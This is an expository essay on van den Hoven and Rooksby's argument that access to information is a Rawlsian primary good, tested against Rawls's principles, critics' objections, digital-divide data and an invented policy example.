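# Van den Hoven and Rooksby on Access to Information as a Rawlsian Primary Good

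## The chapter and the parts of Rawls's theory it uses

The philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven and Emma Rooksby (2008), in *Distributive Justice and the Value of Information*, argue that information is a "primary good". The term comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), who used it for the things citizens need whatever they want out of life, such as civil liberties and income. Rawls held that a society must distribute these goods according to principles of justice. So if van den Hoven and Rooksby are right, someone without access to information may have a complaint against society's institutions, much like someone without the vote or a fair chance at a job.

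The chapter is about when an unequal distribution of information is unjust, rather than merely regrettable. Most differences in what people know don't wrong anyone; for example, one neighbour may follow football and another the bond market. But it seems unjust if only one of them can find out which benefits the law entitles them to, because the welfare office publishes its rules on a website and the other cannot afford an internet connection. A theory of justice should distinguish such cases without relying on how sorry anyone feels for the person left out.

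Van den Hoven and Rooksby's chapter is the eighteenth (pages 376 to 396) in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (Cambridge University Press, 2008), edited by van den Hoven and John Weckert. Van den Hoven was then professor of moral philosophy at Delft University of Technology, and Rooksby was a research fellow at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics in Australia. In their introduction to the collection, the editors write that the chapter examines inequalities of information from a moral standpoint and concludes that information belongs among Rawls's primary goods. They add that the Rawlsian framework supplies criteria for a just distribution of access to information and a theoretical basis for the claim that the digital divide ought to be bridged. Justifying that claim is easier than supplying the criteria, because one can have good reason to narrow a gap without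 knowing in detail what a just distribution would look like.

Laurinda Harman's review of *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* singled out the chapter's attention to poverty, literacy and education alongside access to technology. The chapter is behind a paywall, but Anna Lauren Hoffmann's 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice*, quotes passages from it with page numbers. The dissertation applies Rawls's theory to Google's book-scanning project.

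### The digital divide in 2005 and in 2026

Van den Hoven and Rooksby begin with a fear that several writers voiced in the 1990s, that the world was heading for an "information-apartheid" between those who have information and those who do not. As evidence, they cite *The Digital Divide Report* for 2005, by the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). UNCTAD found that a person in a high-income country was over 22 times more likely to use the internet than a person in a low-income country. Relative to income, internet access in a low-income country cost 150 times as much as a comparable service in a high-income one. Even in lower-middle-income countries, twenty hours of inferior service cost nearly a third of an average month's income. UNCTAD named poverty as the primary cause, but also saw signs that the technology was slowly spreading more evenly.

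Those figures are now out of date. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports in *6.3 billion people now online, yet digital divides persist* (ITU, 2026) that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries use the internet. That is a ratio of just under three, compared with the 22 that UNCTAD found. Part of the change may reflect countries leaving the low-income group as they grew richer, so the two ratios do not describe the same set of people. Still, a ratio of 22 implies that fewer than five in a hundred people in low-income countries were online at the time, and by that measure the improvement is very large.

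Prices have converged less. ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025) found that subscribers in low-income economies spend about 22 times as much of their income on a basic mobile broadband package as subscribers in high-income economies. UNCTAD and ITU priced different services, so the drop from UNCTAD's 150 to ITU's 22 shows that the gap has narrowed, but not exactly how much. In the least developed countries, the median price of mobile broadband in 2026 is 6.1 per cent of national income per person, about three times the 2 per cent that international bodies treat as affordable.

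The ITU also reports that about 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, but only 76 per cent uses the internet. So at least a fifth of the world's people have a signal but are offline. Some are small children, some are presumably not interested, and others cannot pay or lack the skills. A count of people offline includes all of them, but only some have a plausible claim of justice, and deciding which ones do requires an account of what people are owed.

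### The 1995 conference paper

Van den Hoven had proposed such an account thirteen years before the chapter, in *Equal access and social justice*. He wrote the paper for ETHICOMP1995, a conference on the ethics of computing that De Montfort University in Leicester hosted in March 1995. He claimed that "information or access to data relevant to one's legitimate purposes in life" counts as a Rawlsian primary good, and that Rawls's principles therefore apply to the distribution of access to information. He also promised two principles of justice of his own for people who develop information systems, design databases and think about the shape of information infrastructures.

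In the paper, Van den Hoven also criticised the philosophers who had applied Rawls's ideas to health care, education, social security and tax law. He thought the great majority of them had missed that people who design information systems shape what others can do with their lives as much as people who design school programmes and tax systems do. In his view, Rawlsians had also failed to notice that hospitals, schools and governments now used information technology to run themselves, so they were studying these institutions while overlooking how the institutions now worked.

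There are two ideas here, and they lead in somewhat different directions. On one, information is a good, like income, and justice is about who gets how much access to it. On the other, information systems are more like the tax code in that they help distribute all the other goods, and justice is about how people build them. A society could give everyone cheap, fast internet access and still run its welfare offices on a database that wrongly drops eligible claimants. The second idea applies to that database, but the first applies only if the claimants also lack access to some information. The 2008 chapter emphasizes the first idea, as does the title of the 1995 paper, and later critics have mostly targeted that idea.

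### Rawls's two principles and their order

Rawls set out his theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised parts of it in later work. He starts with a thought experiment called the original position, in which representatives of the citizens choose principles for their society. They choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", so they do not know the social position, talents or aims in life of the people they represent. Rawls thought they would choose fair principles because they could not tailor them to anyone's advantage.

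As Rawls words it in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), the first principle gives each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", compatible with the same scheme for everyone else. The basic liberties are a definite list: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that go with the rule of law. The second principle sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. The inequalities must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which means that people have real and not just legal chances of reaching those positions. They must also be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which is called the difference principle.

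To see how the difference principle works, suppose a society has two classes of equal size and can choose among three economic systems. In the first, everyone has 10 units of resources. In the second, the poorer class has 12 and the richer has 30. In the third, the poorer class has 11 and the richer has 60. The society should choose the second system under the difference principle because the poorer class does best there, even though the first system is equal and the third has the largest total.

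Rawls's first principle has priority over his second, so a government may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, never for general prosperity. For example, Rawls says a state may not deny a group political rights on the grounds that its members would block policies needed for economic growth. Within the second principle, fair equality of opportunity has priority over the difference principle.

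Where access to information belongs in this order therefore affects whether economic gains can justify restricting it. Suppose that charging high fees for legal databases made the economy more productive, and that the poorest gained from this. Under the difference principle, the fees might be just. But if they deprived people of a basic liberty, no such gain could justify them. Van den Hoven and Rooksby defend a two-part claim about liberty and opportunity, so they need the upper levels of the order as well as the bottom one.

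Two features of Rawls's theory make it hard to apply directly to the UNCTAD figures. His principles regulate what he called the basic structure, a society's main institutions taken together: its constitution, economic system, legal order and property rules. Technology is missing from that description, as van den Hoven complained in 1995. Rawls also assumed, to simplify, that the society is closed, so that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death. The figures at the front of the 2008 chapter mostly compare countries. The differences between countries may well be unjust, but that does not follow from the two principles as Rawls stated them.

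### Primary goods and the two moral powers

The representatives behind the veil have an obvious problem. They must do their best for people whose aims they do not know. Rawls solved it by letting them reason in terms of primary goods, which are useful to more or less anyone. Rawls lists five kinds:

1. the basic liberties;
2. freedom to move about and to choose an occupation, with a range of opportunities to choose from;
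3. the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility;
4. income and wealth;
5. the social bases of self-respect, by which he meant the features of institutions that people normally need in order to have a lively sense of their own worth.

Information is not on Rawls's list of primary goods, and adding it takes more than showing that it is useful to nearly everyone. Rawls began with a conception of citizens as having two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life worth living. Primary goods are the social conditions and all-purpose means that people generally need to develop and use these two powers and to pursue their particular aims. Rawls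 explicitly declined to identify them by surveying what people want or what their goals have in common, so the fact that 6.3 billion people use the internet does not by itself show that access to information is a primary good. Showing that requires an argument that people cannot properly exercise the moral powers without such access.

There is some support for such an argument in Rawls's text. He writes several times that the basic liberties secure the conditions for the "full and informed exercise" of the moral powers, and it is hard to see how anyone could exercise a power in an informed way without information. But a Rawlsian can reply that information needs no separate entry on the list of primary goods, because free speech and a free press already provide much of it and people can buy the rest out of their income. Rawls was also wary of adding to the basic liberties, which are one part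 of that list. He warned that each new one risks weakening the protection of the most essential liberties, because the liberties may then conflict more often and someone will have to balance them.

Rawls changed the wording of his first principle in 1981, but the 1995 paper quotes the older version, which guaranteed "the most extensive total system" of liberties. That wording seems to support adding any freedom that everyone can share, including a freedom to obtain information. Under the newer wording, "a fully adequate scheme", anyone who wants to add this freedom has to show that it is necessary for the moral powers.

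Primary goods also serve as a public measure of how well off citizens are. The entry *Primary goods, social* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, quotes Rawls's aim of finding a practicable basis for comparing people by objective features of their circumstances "open to view". Income fits this description better than information does, since nobody can look at two citizens and say which holds more information. Access to information is easier to compare, because a statistical office can measure connections, prices and literacy. This is a reason to consider adding access to information, rather than information itself, to the list of primary goods.

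### The worth of liberty

Rawls discussed the effects of ignorance outside his account of primary goods, in reply to critics who objected that equal liberties are a formality when some people are rich and others poor. He distinguished a liberty from its worth. A person has a liberty when the law entitles her to do something and forbids others to interfere. The worth of that liberty is how much use she can make of it, given her means and knowledge. Rawls wrote that "ignorance and poverty" stop people from exercising their rights, but he counted such obstacles as lowering the worth of liberty, not as restricting liberty itself. For example, if two citizens have the same legal right to inspect a planning application published online, but one has no internet connection and cannot follow the official language, then on Rawls's view both are equally free to inspect it, but the freedom is worth much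 less to her.

As the Lexicon's entry *Liberty, equal worth of* (2015) explains, Rawls used the distinction between liberty and its worth to argue that liberty and equality need not compete. Everyone has the same basic liberties, but these may be worth more to some people than to others. The difference principle compensates for this by giving the least advantaged the largest stock of means that any workable arrangement could give them.

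Rawls made one exception, for the political liberties. These must have roughly equal worth for all citizens, so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions. He reasoned that politics has limited room, and people with greater means can band together and crowd out the rest. The exception is part of the first principle. If a citizen cannot learn what the government is doing or how to register to vote, a defender of equal access to information can therefore appeal to the fair value of her political liberties, without first showing that information is a primary good in its own right. This argument does not cover information about jobs, medicine or hobbies.

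Rawls considered extending the same guarantee to all the liberties and rejected the idea. He thought that equal shares of every primary good would be irrational, given the requirements of efficiency and social organisation, and that a fixed bundle for each citizen would be superfluous, since the difference principle already provides for the least advantaged. The remaining option was to give people more when their deepest commitments cost more. His example was believers who feel bound to make distant pilgrimages or build magnificent temples. He expected bitter conflict if the state paid for these and gave less to people with modest religious needs.

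The pilgrim example raises a problem for van den Hoven's 1995 formula, "data relevant to one's legitimate purposes in life". Some purposes require far more data than others. An amateur genealogist may want every parish register in Europe, while her neighbour wants only a bus timetable. If justice required giving people all the data their purposes called for, the genealogist's claim would be like the pilgrim's, and Rawls would reject it. The formula is easier to defend if it covers only the kind of access that people need to form and revise their plans, whatever those plans are. Even then, Rawls's remark about ignorance would mean that most failures of access reduce the worth of liberty, which falls under the second principle. A defender who wants the first principle to protect access has to explain why some of these failures count as losses of liberty.

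## The argument that access to information is a primary good

On Rawls's test, access to information is a primary good only if citizens need it to develop and use their moral powers, whatever their aims. Van den Hoven and Rooksby argue that they do need it, because nobody can plan a life rationally without it. Going by Hoffmann's account of the chapter, the argument (pages 382–383) runs roughly as follows:

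1. Citizens form plans for their lives, revise them and try to carry them out.
2. They cannot do this rationally without relevant information.
3. This is true whatever their plans are.
4. Anything that citizens need for forming, revising and pursuing their plans, whatever the plans are, is a primary good.
5. So access to relevant information is a primary good.

The argument starts from people's capacity to step back and ask whether they are living the life they want. Many people drift into a job and a marriage without making anything like a plan, but Rawls would still count them as having this capacity. The argument concerns what they need to exercise it well.

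Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "rationally". A school-leaver could choose between nursing and the family farm by tossing a coin, but to choose rationally she has to find out what the training costs, what nurses earn and whether the farm is in debt. In *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*, Van den Hoven says more generally that people need information to deliberate, plan, choose and form preferences, and that they do all of these worse if the information is inaccessible, wrong or incomplete.

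Kurtulmus, in *The Epistemic Basic Structure*, credits van den Hoven and Rooksby with the observation about forming and revising plans, and adds that having more of the other primary goods cannot make up for a lack of knowledge. Although people can buy information, this seems right at least where they are unaware of their ignorance. For example, a rich patient won't ask for a treatment she has never heard of, even if she could afford it.

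Premise 3 needs more care, because different plans call for different information. A fisherman and a monk can both use money, but only the fisherman has much use for a tide table. So no single item of information is all-purpose in the way income is. But nearly everyone can use access to a large and varied stock of information, such as a good library, where the fisherman and the monk can find different things. Even a hermit needed to know something about the alternatives when he chose that life, and he will need to know about them again if he comes to doubt his choice.

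### Why the conclusion has two parts

Rawls's principles treat different primary goods differently, so van den Hoven and Rooksby also have to say which principle governs access to information. On page 386, they classify information liberty, the freedom to acquire information relevant to planning one's life, as a basic liberty under the first principle. They place opportunities to acquire such information under the opportunity principle, which also covers opportunities for education.

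Their example of a national network that reaches the cities but not the countryside (page 385) helps to show why they need both parts. If the state guaranteed only information liberty, it would do little for the villagers, because nobody is stopping them from reading anything. If it guaranteed only equal opportunities, it could connect every village and then block all material on contraception or minority religions, because the block would restrict villagers and city-dwellers equally.

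Whether information liberty is a basic liberty depends on what makes a liberty basic. *What Are Basic Liberties?* reconstructs Rawls as holding that a liberty is basic if and only if it is necessary for the social conditions in which people can fully exercise their moral powers in at least one of two "fundamental cases". The first is applying principles of justice to society's institutions and policies. The second is forming, revising and rationally pursuing a conception of the good over a complete life. Van den Hoven and Rooksby use almost the same words to describe what people need information for.

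The paper argues that necessity is too strict a test for whether a liberty is basic. It borrows the philosopher Samuel Arnold's example of a law that confines people to their own metropolitan area. Such a law plainly violates freedom of movement, which Rawls counts as basic, but it is possible, though unlikely, that everyone under it would still exercise both moral powers fully. A looser test, on which a liberty is basic if it enables people to exercise the powers, is too broad, since income does that too. The paper therefore proposes that a liberty is basic if people's moral powers are sufficiently likely to be stunted without it. It also counts freedoms such as political satire, which people might lose without any damage to their moral powers, as basic if restricting them would breach Rawls's principle that the state must exercise power under a constitution whose essentials all citizens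 can reasonably endorse.

Information liberty does well on the probability test. Suppose a government made it a crime to look up any occupation, religion or medical treatment that it had not approved. Some citizens would still plan their lives sensibly, thanks to luck or wise relatives, so information liberty would fail the strict test just as freedom of movement does. But many others would very likely plan badly or never think of the alternatives. A ban on looking up old football results would fall far short of the threshold, though it might well be illegitimate for other reasons.

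However, freedom of thought and liberty of conscience, which are already on Rawls's list, would rule out most of what this imaginary government does. Information liberty therefore looks more like a central part of those liberties than a new one. This probably helps van den Hoven and Rooksby, because Rawls was reluctant to lengthen the list and they can say that they are only making its contents explicit. The drawback is that the liberty, understood in this way, protects people against censorship but not against a lack of infrastructure, such as cables.

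The missing cables fall under the opportunity principle. Rawls held that people with the same talents, and the same willingness to use them, should have the same prospects of reaching desirable positions, whatever class they were born into. If a village child never learns that a scholarship exists and an equally gifted city child does, their prospects differ for a reason unrelated to their talents or their willingness to use them.

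Because fair equality of opportunity has priority over the difference principle, it also matters which of the two applies to the network. Suppose that extending the network to the countryside would mean cutting the poorest households' yearly benefit from 3,000 euros to 2,800, and that these households would be better off overall with the money. Under the difference principle alone, the government should leave the villages unconnected, but fair equality of opportunity would require connecting them if village children would otherwise have worse prospects than equally gifted city children and no cheaper remedy would work.

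The comparison with education works less well for information unrelated to careers. Fair equality of opportunity concerns jobs and offices, so it covers a list of vacancies or a course catalogue, but not obviously a guide to childbirth or to Buddhism. As Kurtulmus notes, Rawls also valued education because it teaches people their rights and supports their sense of their own worth by letting them take part in the culture of their society. Those are good reasons for making information widely available too, but they are not reasons of fair opportunity in Rawls's technical sense. So the opportunity principle covers only some of the information that people need to plan their lives.

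### The villagers' liberty and its worth

A Rawlsian can grant that the villagers are badly off and still deny that anyone has restricted their liberty. The law allows them to seek the same information as people in the cities. They lack the means to do so, but for Rawls that lowers only the worth of their liberty. If this is right, their complaint falls under the second principle, not the first.

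Some philosophers reject Rawls's distinction and say that a lack of money is itself a lack of freedom, because the law stops people from taking what they cannot pay for. Their view would support the claim that a city family lacks freedom if it cannot afford a subscription, since the provider will cut the family off and the police may come if they tap the line anyway. It gives less support to the same claim about the villagers, because there is no line from which anyone could bar them.

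Van den Hoven and Rooksby instead draw on Thomas Pogge (page 389), a philosopher known for his work on Rawls and global justice, for the idea that a society has to meet certain basic needs alongside the basic liberties. In the case of information, people need access and enough training to use it. On this view, the villagers have an urgent claim even if nobody has interfered with them, because their society has guaranteed them a liberty without the minimum they need to use it.

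Rawls's work offers support for this. He did not think that liberty has strict priority in all circumstances. According to *Rawls on Liberty*, course notes from Pomona College, a society must first have satisfied people's "basic wants" and reached conditions in which it can effectively establish the rights in question, though this bar appears to be fairly low. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls went further and allowed that a principle requiring society to meet citizens' basic needs might come before the first principle, at least insofar as citizens need this to understand their liberties and make good use of them. Literacy is clearly such a need, and some form of internet access plausibly is too in a country where the government publishes its laws and takes applications only online.

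Van den Hoven and Rooksby can answer one version of the objection well by appealing to basic needs. They don't have to show that the villagers are unfree, because a claim to the means of using a liberty can be as urgent as a claim to the liberty itself. But basic needs are only a minimum. A terminal in the village library, with someone to explain how it works, might meet those needs even if every household in the capital has a fast connection. To show that the remaining gap is unjust, van den Hoven and Rooksby have to rely on fair equality of opportunity, the fair value of the political liberties or the difference principle, and these cover only some of what the villagers lack.

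In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge also argues that harms which social rules mandate or authorise should count for more than equivalent harms which the rules merely fail to prevent. By that standard, a government that forbids villagers to go online does worse than one that has never built them a network, even if the villagers end up equally ignorant. But real cases may be harder to classify. Suppose the government has given one company an exclusive licence, the company serves only the cities, and the villagers would be prosecuted if they put up their own mast. Then the law restricts the villagers' liberty and is part of the reason they are offline.

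### Information that people are better off without

Kay Mathiesen, who works on the ethics of information, criticised van den Hoven's theory several years before the 2008 chapter. *Object oriented goodness* (2004), a response to her article *What is Information Ethics?*, describes her as contesting the "rival theories" of van den Hoven and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. According to Hoffmann, she objected to van den Hoven that it can be morally desirable for someone to lack certain information. This makes it harder to treat information like income, because the parties in Rawls's original position assume that they would prefer more of any primary good to less.

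Cases that fit the objection are easy to find. Floridi, in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, a chapter in the same volume as van den Hoven and Rooksby's, observes that people may need to go without information to protect anonymity, treat others fairly or evaluate them without bias. His most pointed example is Rawls's own veil of ignorance. An examiner, similarly, marks more fairly without knowing whose paper it is.

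The best reply is that van den Hoven and Rooksby defend access to relevant information, not possession of as much information as possible. Van den Hoven had already limited the claim in 1995 to data relevant to a person's legitimate purposes. The examiner doesn't need the candidates' names to plan her own life, so the claim gives her no right to them. *The moral significance of the internet in information* (2004) supports such a limit by arguing that a thing's being informative is not enough to show that it has intrinsic value, which casts doubt on any fundamental right to information in general. Kurtulmus similarly argues that the principles of justice should govern the opportunity to acquire knowledge rather than its possession, so someone who chooses not to use that opportunity suffers no injustice.

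This also accounts for people who don't want to know something about themselves. A man whose mother had Huntington's disease may prefer not to find out whether he has inherited it, and he can have access to the test without taking it. Rawls said something similar about primary goods in general. The parties can safely assume that they want more of them, because nobody will force them to accept more if they turn out not to want it. Information is a little harder to refuse than money, since a careless relative can reveal it and the man cannot then unlearn it. But that is a reason to let people control what information reaches them, not to deny them access.

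The reply is weaker where one person's plans depend on another person's secret. A woman conceived from donated sperm may want to know who the donor was, perhaps because she would like his medical history before deciding whether to have children. The information is relevant to planning her life, and her purpose is legitimate. But the donor may have agreed to donate only because the clinic promised him anonymity. Calling access to information a primary good does not settle which of them should prevail. The same is true of other things on Rawls's list, since basic liberties can also conflict.

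Mathiesen can make this objection and still hold that access to information is important for justice. In *Toward a Political Philosophy of Information*, Mathiesen (2015) builds on Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that political rules need a justification acceptable to everyone they bind. She gives access to information a central role in that process. She and van den Hoven therefore seem to disagree less about whether access matters than about whether "primary good" is the right name for it.

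### Importance and the moral powers

Hoffmann objects to how the proposal extends Rawls's list of primary goods. A good belongs on the list only if it can be derived from the conception of citizens as having the two moral powers, however important it has become in modern life. If importance were enough, the list would grow with every successful technology and would have to include electricity, bank accounts and refrigeration.

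Some arguments for the value of information would fail this test. In his chapter on normative theories, van den Hoven describes the computer ethicist James Moor's "core values", which include knowledge. Moor claims that every community values these things and would soon cease to exist if it did not. That may well be true, but Rawls declined to build his list on claims about what communities want and what keeps them going.

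The life-planning argument is better than this, because the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good is one of the two moral powers. It does much less to connect information with the other power, the capacity for a sense of justice, which is why Kurtulmus later argued from both. Still, one power may be enough. A liberty can qualify as basic through either of Rawls's two fundamental cases, and it would be odd to hold the other primary goods to a stricter standard.

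Substituting electricity for information tests whether the argument would count too many things as primary goods. People in a modern society can carry out hardly any plan without electricity, but they can form and revise plans without it. Information is different because it is part of deliberation. Weighing two ways of life partly consists in considering what one knows about them. Van den Hoven and Rooksby can therefore count information as a primary good without counting everything that is useful for carrying out plans. Their argument is strongest when it concerns forming and revising plans, since information that only helps people carry them out is in much the same position as electricity.

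Other proposals to extend Rawls's list of primary goods must also connect the new good to the moral powers. Fishman and MacKay argue, from evidence about the social causes of good and bad health, that the "social bases of health" should be a primary good. The phrase echoes Rawls's "social bases of self-respect". Both refer to "social bases" because institutions can distribute only some of the conditions for health or self-respect. Access is similarly a condition for having information. But evidence that institutions affect people's health, or what people know, shows only that a society could distribute these conditions more fairly, not that they are connected to the moral powers.

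Hoffmann is right that importance alone does not make something a primary good, but changes in what is important can still affect what counts as one. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls wrote that to identify the primary goods one must look to social requirements and the normal circumstances of life in a democratic society. Those circumstances change, even if the moral powers do not. A farmer in 1900 could plan his life with the help of a newspaper, a priest and the talk at the market. His great-granddaughter may find that the college prospectus, the crop prices and the doctor's appointments are all online. Under the life-planning argument, both have a claim to information, but she needs an internet connection to get it and he did not.

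## Applying the argument to digital divides and data policy

Rawls wrote his principles for a single society, so they apply most directly to divides within a country. Rich countries have these too. The UNCTAD report that van den Hoven and Rooksby cite found considerable divides in high-income countries between urban and rural areas, between men and women, and between age groups and racial groups. To judge whether such a divide is unjust, one can turn the chapter's argument into five questions:

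1. Which information is at stake?
2. Do people need it to form, revise or pursue their plans?
3. Who lacks it?
4. What blocks them: the law, a lack of coverage, the price or a lack of skill?
5. Which principle does this failure breach?

Figures on internet use don't settle the first two questions. Alfreda Dudley and Karen Mather apply van den Hoven's 1995 claim to the racial digital divide in the United States. They cite a US government report on what people did online. Some 67 per cent of users looked for information about goods and services, 62 per cent for news, weather and sports, and 16 per cent for job-related benefits. Someone who is offline misses all of this, but much of it has little to do with planning a life.

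Van den Hoven and Rooksby use a stricter standard for access than the one behind most statistics. They define access to information (page 381) as a level of access to an informative object that is "sufficient to produce knowledge". A person who can open a web page but cannot understand it therefore lacks access, even though a statistical office would count that person as an internet user.

### An invented example

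Suppose a government closes its benefits offices and moves the service online. Of the 1,000 citizens who must use it, 700 can do so. Another 150 live where there is no coverage, 100 cannot afford a connection, and 50 have a connection but lack the skill to use the site. (The example and all its figures are invented.)

The website holds both the rules about who can claim what and the application form, and people need them for different reasons. The rules clearly bear on life planning. A woman deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father has to know whether the state would pay her a carer's allowance. If she has already decided but cannot submit the form, she mainly loses money, and Rawls's theory already covers income without van den Hoven and Rooksby's argument.

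None of the 300 has lost their information liberty, because nobody forbids them to read the rules. The agency would restrict that liberty if it kept the rules secret or barred former prisoners from the site. As things stand, the 300 have to base their claims on the opportunity half of the two-part claim or on basic needs.

The 150 without coverage have a claim of fair opportunity if the site advertises something like retraining grants, since equally able and willing people in the towns can find out about the grants and they cannot. For the carer's allowance, they would do better to appeal to basic needs.

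The 100 who cannot afford a connection can make the same claims. They need the website to claim the income that would pay for a connection, so the state can't reasonably tell them to buy one first. This holds even if, as a Rawlsian might reply, their real problem is poverty and the missing connection is only a symptom.

The 50 who lack the skill would gain nothing from a mast or a cheaper tariff. Van den Hoven and Rooksby's appeal to basic needs explicitly covers them, because those needs include enough training to use the information.

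All 300 can add that the government itself made the internet necessary. This makes their complaint stronger on Pogge's view that harms the rules mandate count for more than harms they merely fail to prevent. An obvious remedy is therefore to bring back a paper form and a telephone line.

### Choosing between two remedies

Now suppose that the government refuses to do that, and has 100,000 euros a year to spend. It can put up a mast for the 150 people without coverage, or it can pay for connections for the 100 who cannot afford them. With the mast, each of the 150 would claim 1,000 euros a year in benefits that they now miss. With the subsidy, each of the 100 would claim 1,200 euros. Average yearly incomes in the three groups would be as follows:

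| Group | Now | With the mast | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage (150 people) | 14,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| Cannot afford it (100 people) | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10,200 |
| Lack the skill (50 people) | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The mast helps more people and brings in more money overall (150,000 euros against 120,000), but the subsidy does more for the poorest. The two-part claim, as Hoffmann reports it, does not rank the two remedies, because neither affects anyone's information liberty and both make opportunities less unequal without making them equal. A government can take fair equality of opportunity as its goal, but the principle does not determine which of two shortfalls to repair first when the government can afford to repair only one.

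The difference principle does favour the subsidy, because the worst-off group would have 10,200 euros with it and 9,000 with the mast. But Rawls meant the principle for choosing between whole economic and legal systems, so using it on a single budget line borrows his reasoning without strictly applying his theory. If fair equality of opportunity favoured either remedy, it would also take priority over the difference principle.

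However, the difference principle gives information no special weight. If the government handed out the 100,000 euros instead, each of the poorest would get 1,000, less than the 1,200 they would gain from being connected. But if the connections cost 130,000 euros, handing out that money would give each of them 1,300, and cash would be the better policy. Anyone who thinks citizens should be able to look up the rules even when cash would make them richer needs to appeal to one of the higher principles or to basic needs.

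Writers on the digital divide disagree about whether to use the difference principle. Duff (2006), in *Neo-Rawlsian Co-ordinates*, reports that Don Fallis defends it as the right goal for policy and that Elizabeth Hendrix rejects it. Hendrix argues that Rawls's tolerance of inequality harms the worst-off, and points to underfunded information technology in schools in poor parts of the American South. This seems unfair to Rawls, since it is hard to see how underfunding a school benefits its pupils. But Hendrix has a point about how people may use the principle in practice, because a politician can defend almost any inequality by predicting that the poor will eventually gain from it. Duff, who sides with Rawls, asks that inequalities "demonstrably" work for the good of all and especially of the worst-off, which puts the burden of proof on the politician.

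### Duff's three types of information

Duff (2011) later proposed a more definite rule in *The Rawls-Tawney theorem and the digital divide in postindustrial society*, which combines the ideas of Rawls and R. H. Tawney, an English economic historian and socialist. Duff treats the digital divide as a problem of how society distributes important information, with computers and cables mattering only as a means. He sorts information into three types. Under his rule, everyone has an equal right to civic information, such as electoral data. News and scientific information may be distributed unequally, but only within limits. The market can distribute everything else.

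This scheme is easier to use than the two-part claim in one respect, because a government following it would know in advance which inequalities to worry about. Such a government would publish election results and the text of its laws free of charge, might subsidise newspapers or scientific journals, and would not intervene in film streaming. In the invented example, the benefit rules presumably count as civic information, so all 300 people have an equal right to them. But that right doesn't help decide between the mast and the subsidy.

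Hoffmann objects that information of the third type can matter to people's self-respect, and Rawls counts the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods. For example, a teenager who speaks a minority language may never have come across a novel or television series in it. If the market is too small for anyone to produce or distribute such works, the teenager has no grounds for complaint under Duff's scheme, even though growing up without them may well affect their sense of self-worth.

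Duff could move minority-language culture into the second type. But the same novel may be light entertainment for one reader and the first sign to another that people like them are worth writing about. Any scheme that sorts information by subject will have this problem, because the effect of information depends partly on who reads it. The objection counts against leaving the whole third type to the market without considering who would lack access, though it doesn't show that the state should pay for all culture.

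### Drahos on intellectual property

Copyright and patents can block access to information even when the network reaches everyone. In *A Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (1996, reissued in 2016), the legal scholar Peter Drahos treats these rights as privileges that the state grants for a purpose and that carry duties. He rejects the "proprietarian" view, which bases them on a link between labour and property. He applies the difference principle to them and concludes in favour of limited monopoly rights.

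A patent on a medicine lets a company charge a high price, which is bad for poor patients now. But without a patent the company might never have developed the drug, which would be worse for them. Under the difference principle, the patent should be only as long and as broad as serves the worst-off. Judging that requires evidence about how much research patents encourage, so people who accept the principle can still disagree about patent law.

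Van den Hoven and Rooksby's claim would sometimes lead to a stricter result. Suppose copyright keeps a guide to living with a disability from people who need it to plan their lives, but strict copyright makes the poorest better off overall. As with the fees for legal databases, that gain could justify the restriction only if access to the guide is not a basic liberty.

The chapter allows restrictions on the use of intellectual property to limit the equal liberty of access. To fit this with Rawls's priority rule, one would have to defend copyright as a way of protecting liberty, perhaps by arguing that authors who can earn a living give everyone more to read. That defence is plausible for a copyright term of some years, but much less so for one that lasts decades after the author's death.

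### The FuturICT proposal

A different problem of access arises when a few organisations hold data about whole populations. FuturICT was a proposal for a large European research project that would collect such data, use it to model society, and make the results available to everyone. In *FuturICT*, a paper on the project's ethics, van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues (2012) complain that people constantly generate data about themselves that society often cannot use to improve their lives. Companies such as Google and Facebook can use this data, and for some purposes, including public health, they make better predictions than governments.

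Van den Hoven and Rooksby propose to treat access to certain types of information as a primary good. Their list includes information about health, politics, employment, education, food quality, transport, housing and the weather. They mean types of information rather than particular items. For example, someone who has settled down may have little use for housing advertisements, but would still want to be able to consult them.

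Van den Hoven is the first of the paper's six authors, so the proposal continues his own work and is not independent support for it. Rooksby is not among the six. The passage proposing this cites Rawls, but the 2008 chapter appears only in the bibliography. The passage's argument is also weaker than the chapter's. It claims that every reasonable and rational person would like to have access to these types of information, which does not meet Rawls's test.

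The proposal also goes further than the two-part claim, however, because it includes a version of the difference principle, on which inequalities in access must be to the greatest benefit of the "informationally" least advantaged. This changes who counts as worst-off. A wealthy recluse with no internet connection has less access to information than an office cleaner with a cheap smartphone, but Rawls would count the cleaner as worse off. In the invented benefits example, both versions of the principle happen to pick out the same people, since the poorest are also offline.

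Van den Hoven and colleagues themselves raise a difficulty about "positional" goods, whose value to one person depends on how much others have. They compare three ways of distributing a good among three people: (15, 10, 5), (6, 5, 4) and (3, 3, 3). The difference principle favours the first, because the worst-off person gets 5 rather than 4 or 3. This makes sense if the good is apples, but if it is bullets and everyone has a gun, the equal distribution is better. They think access to financial databases is more like the bullets, since a trader with 5 units does badly against one with 15.

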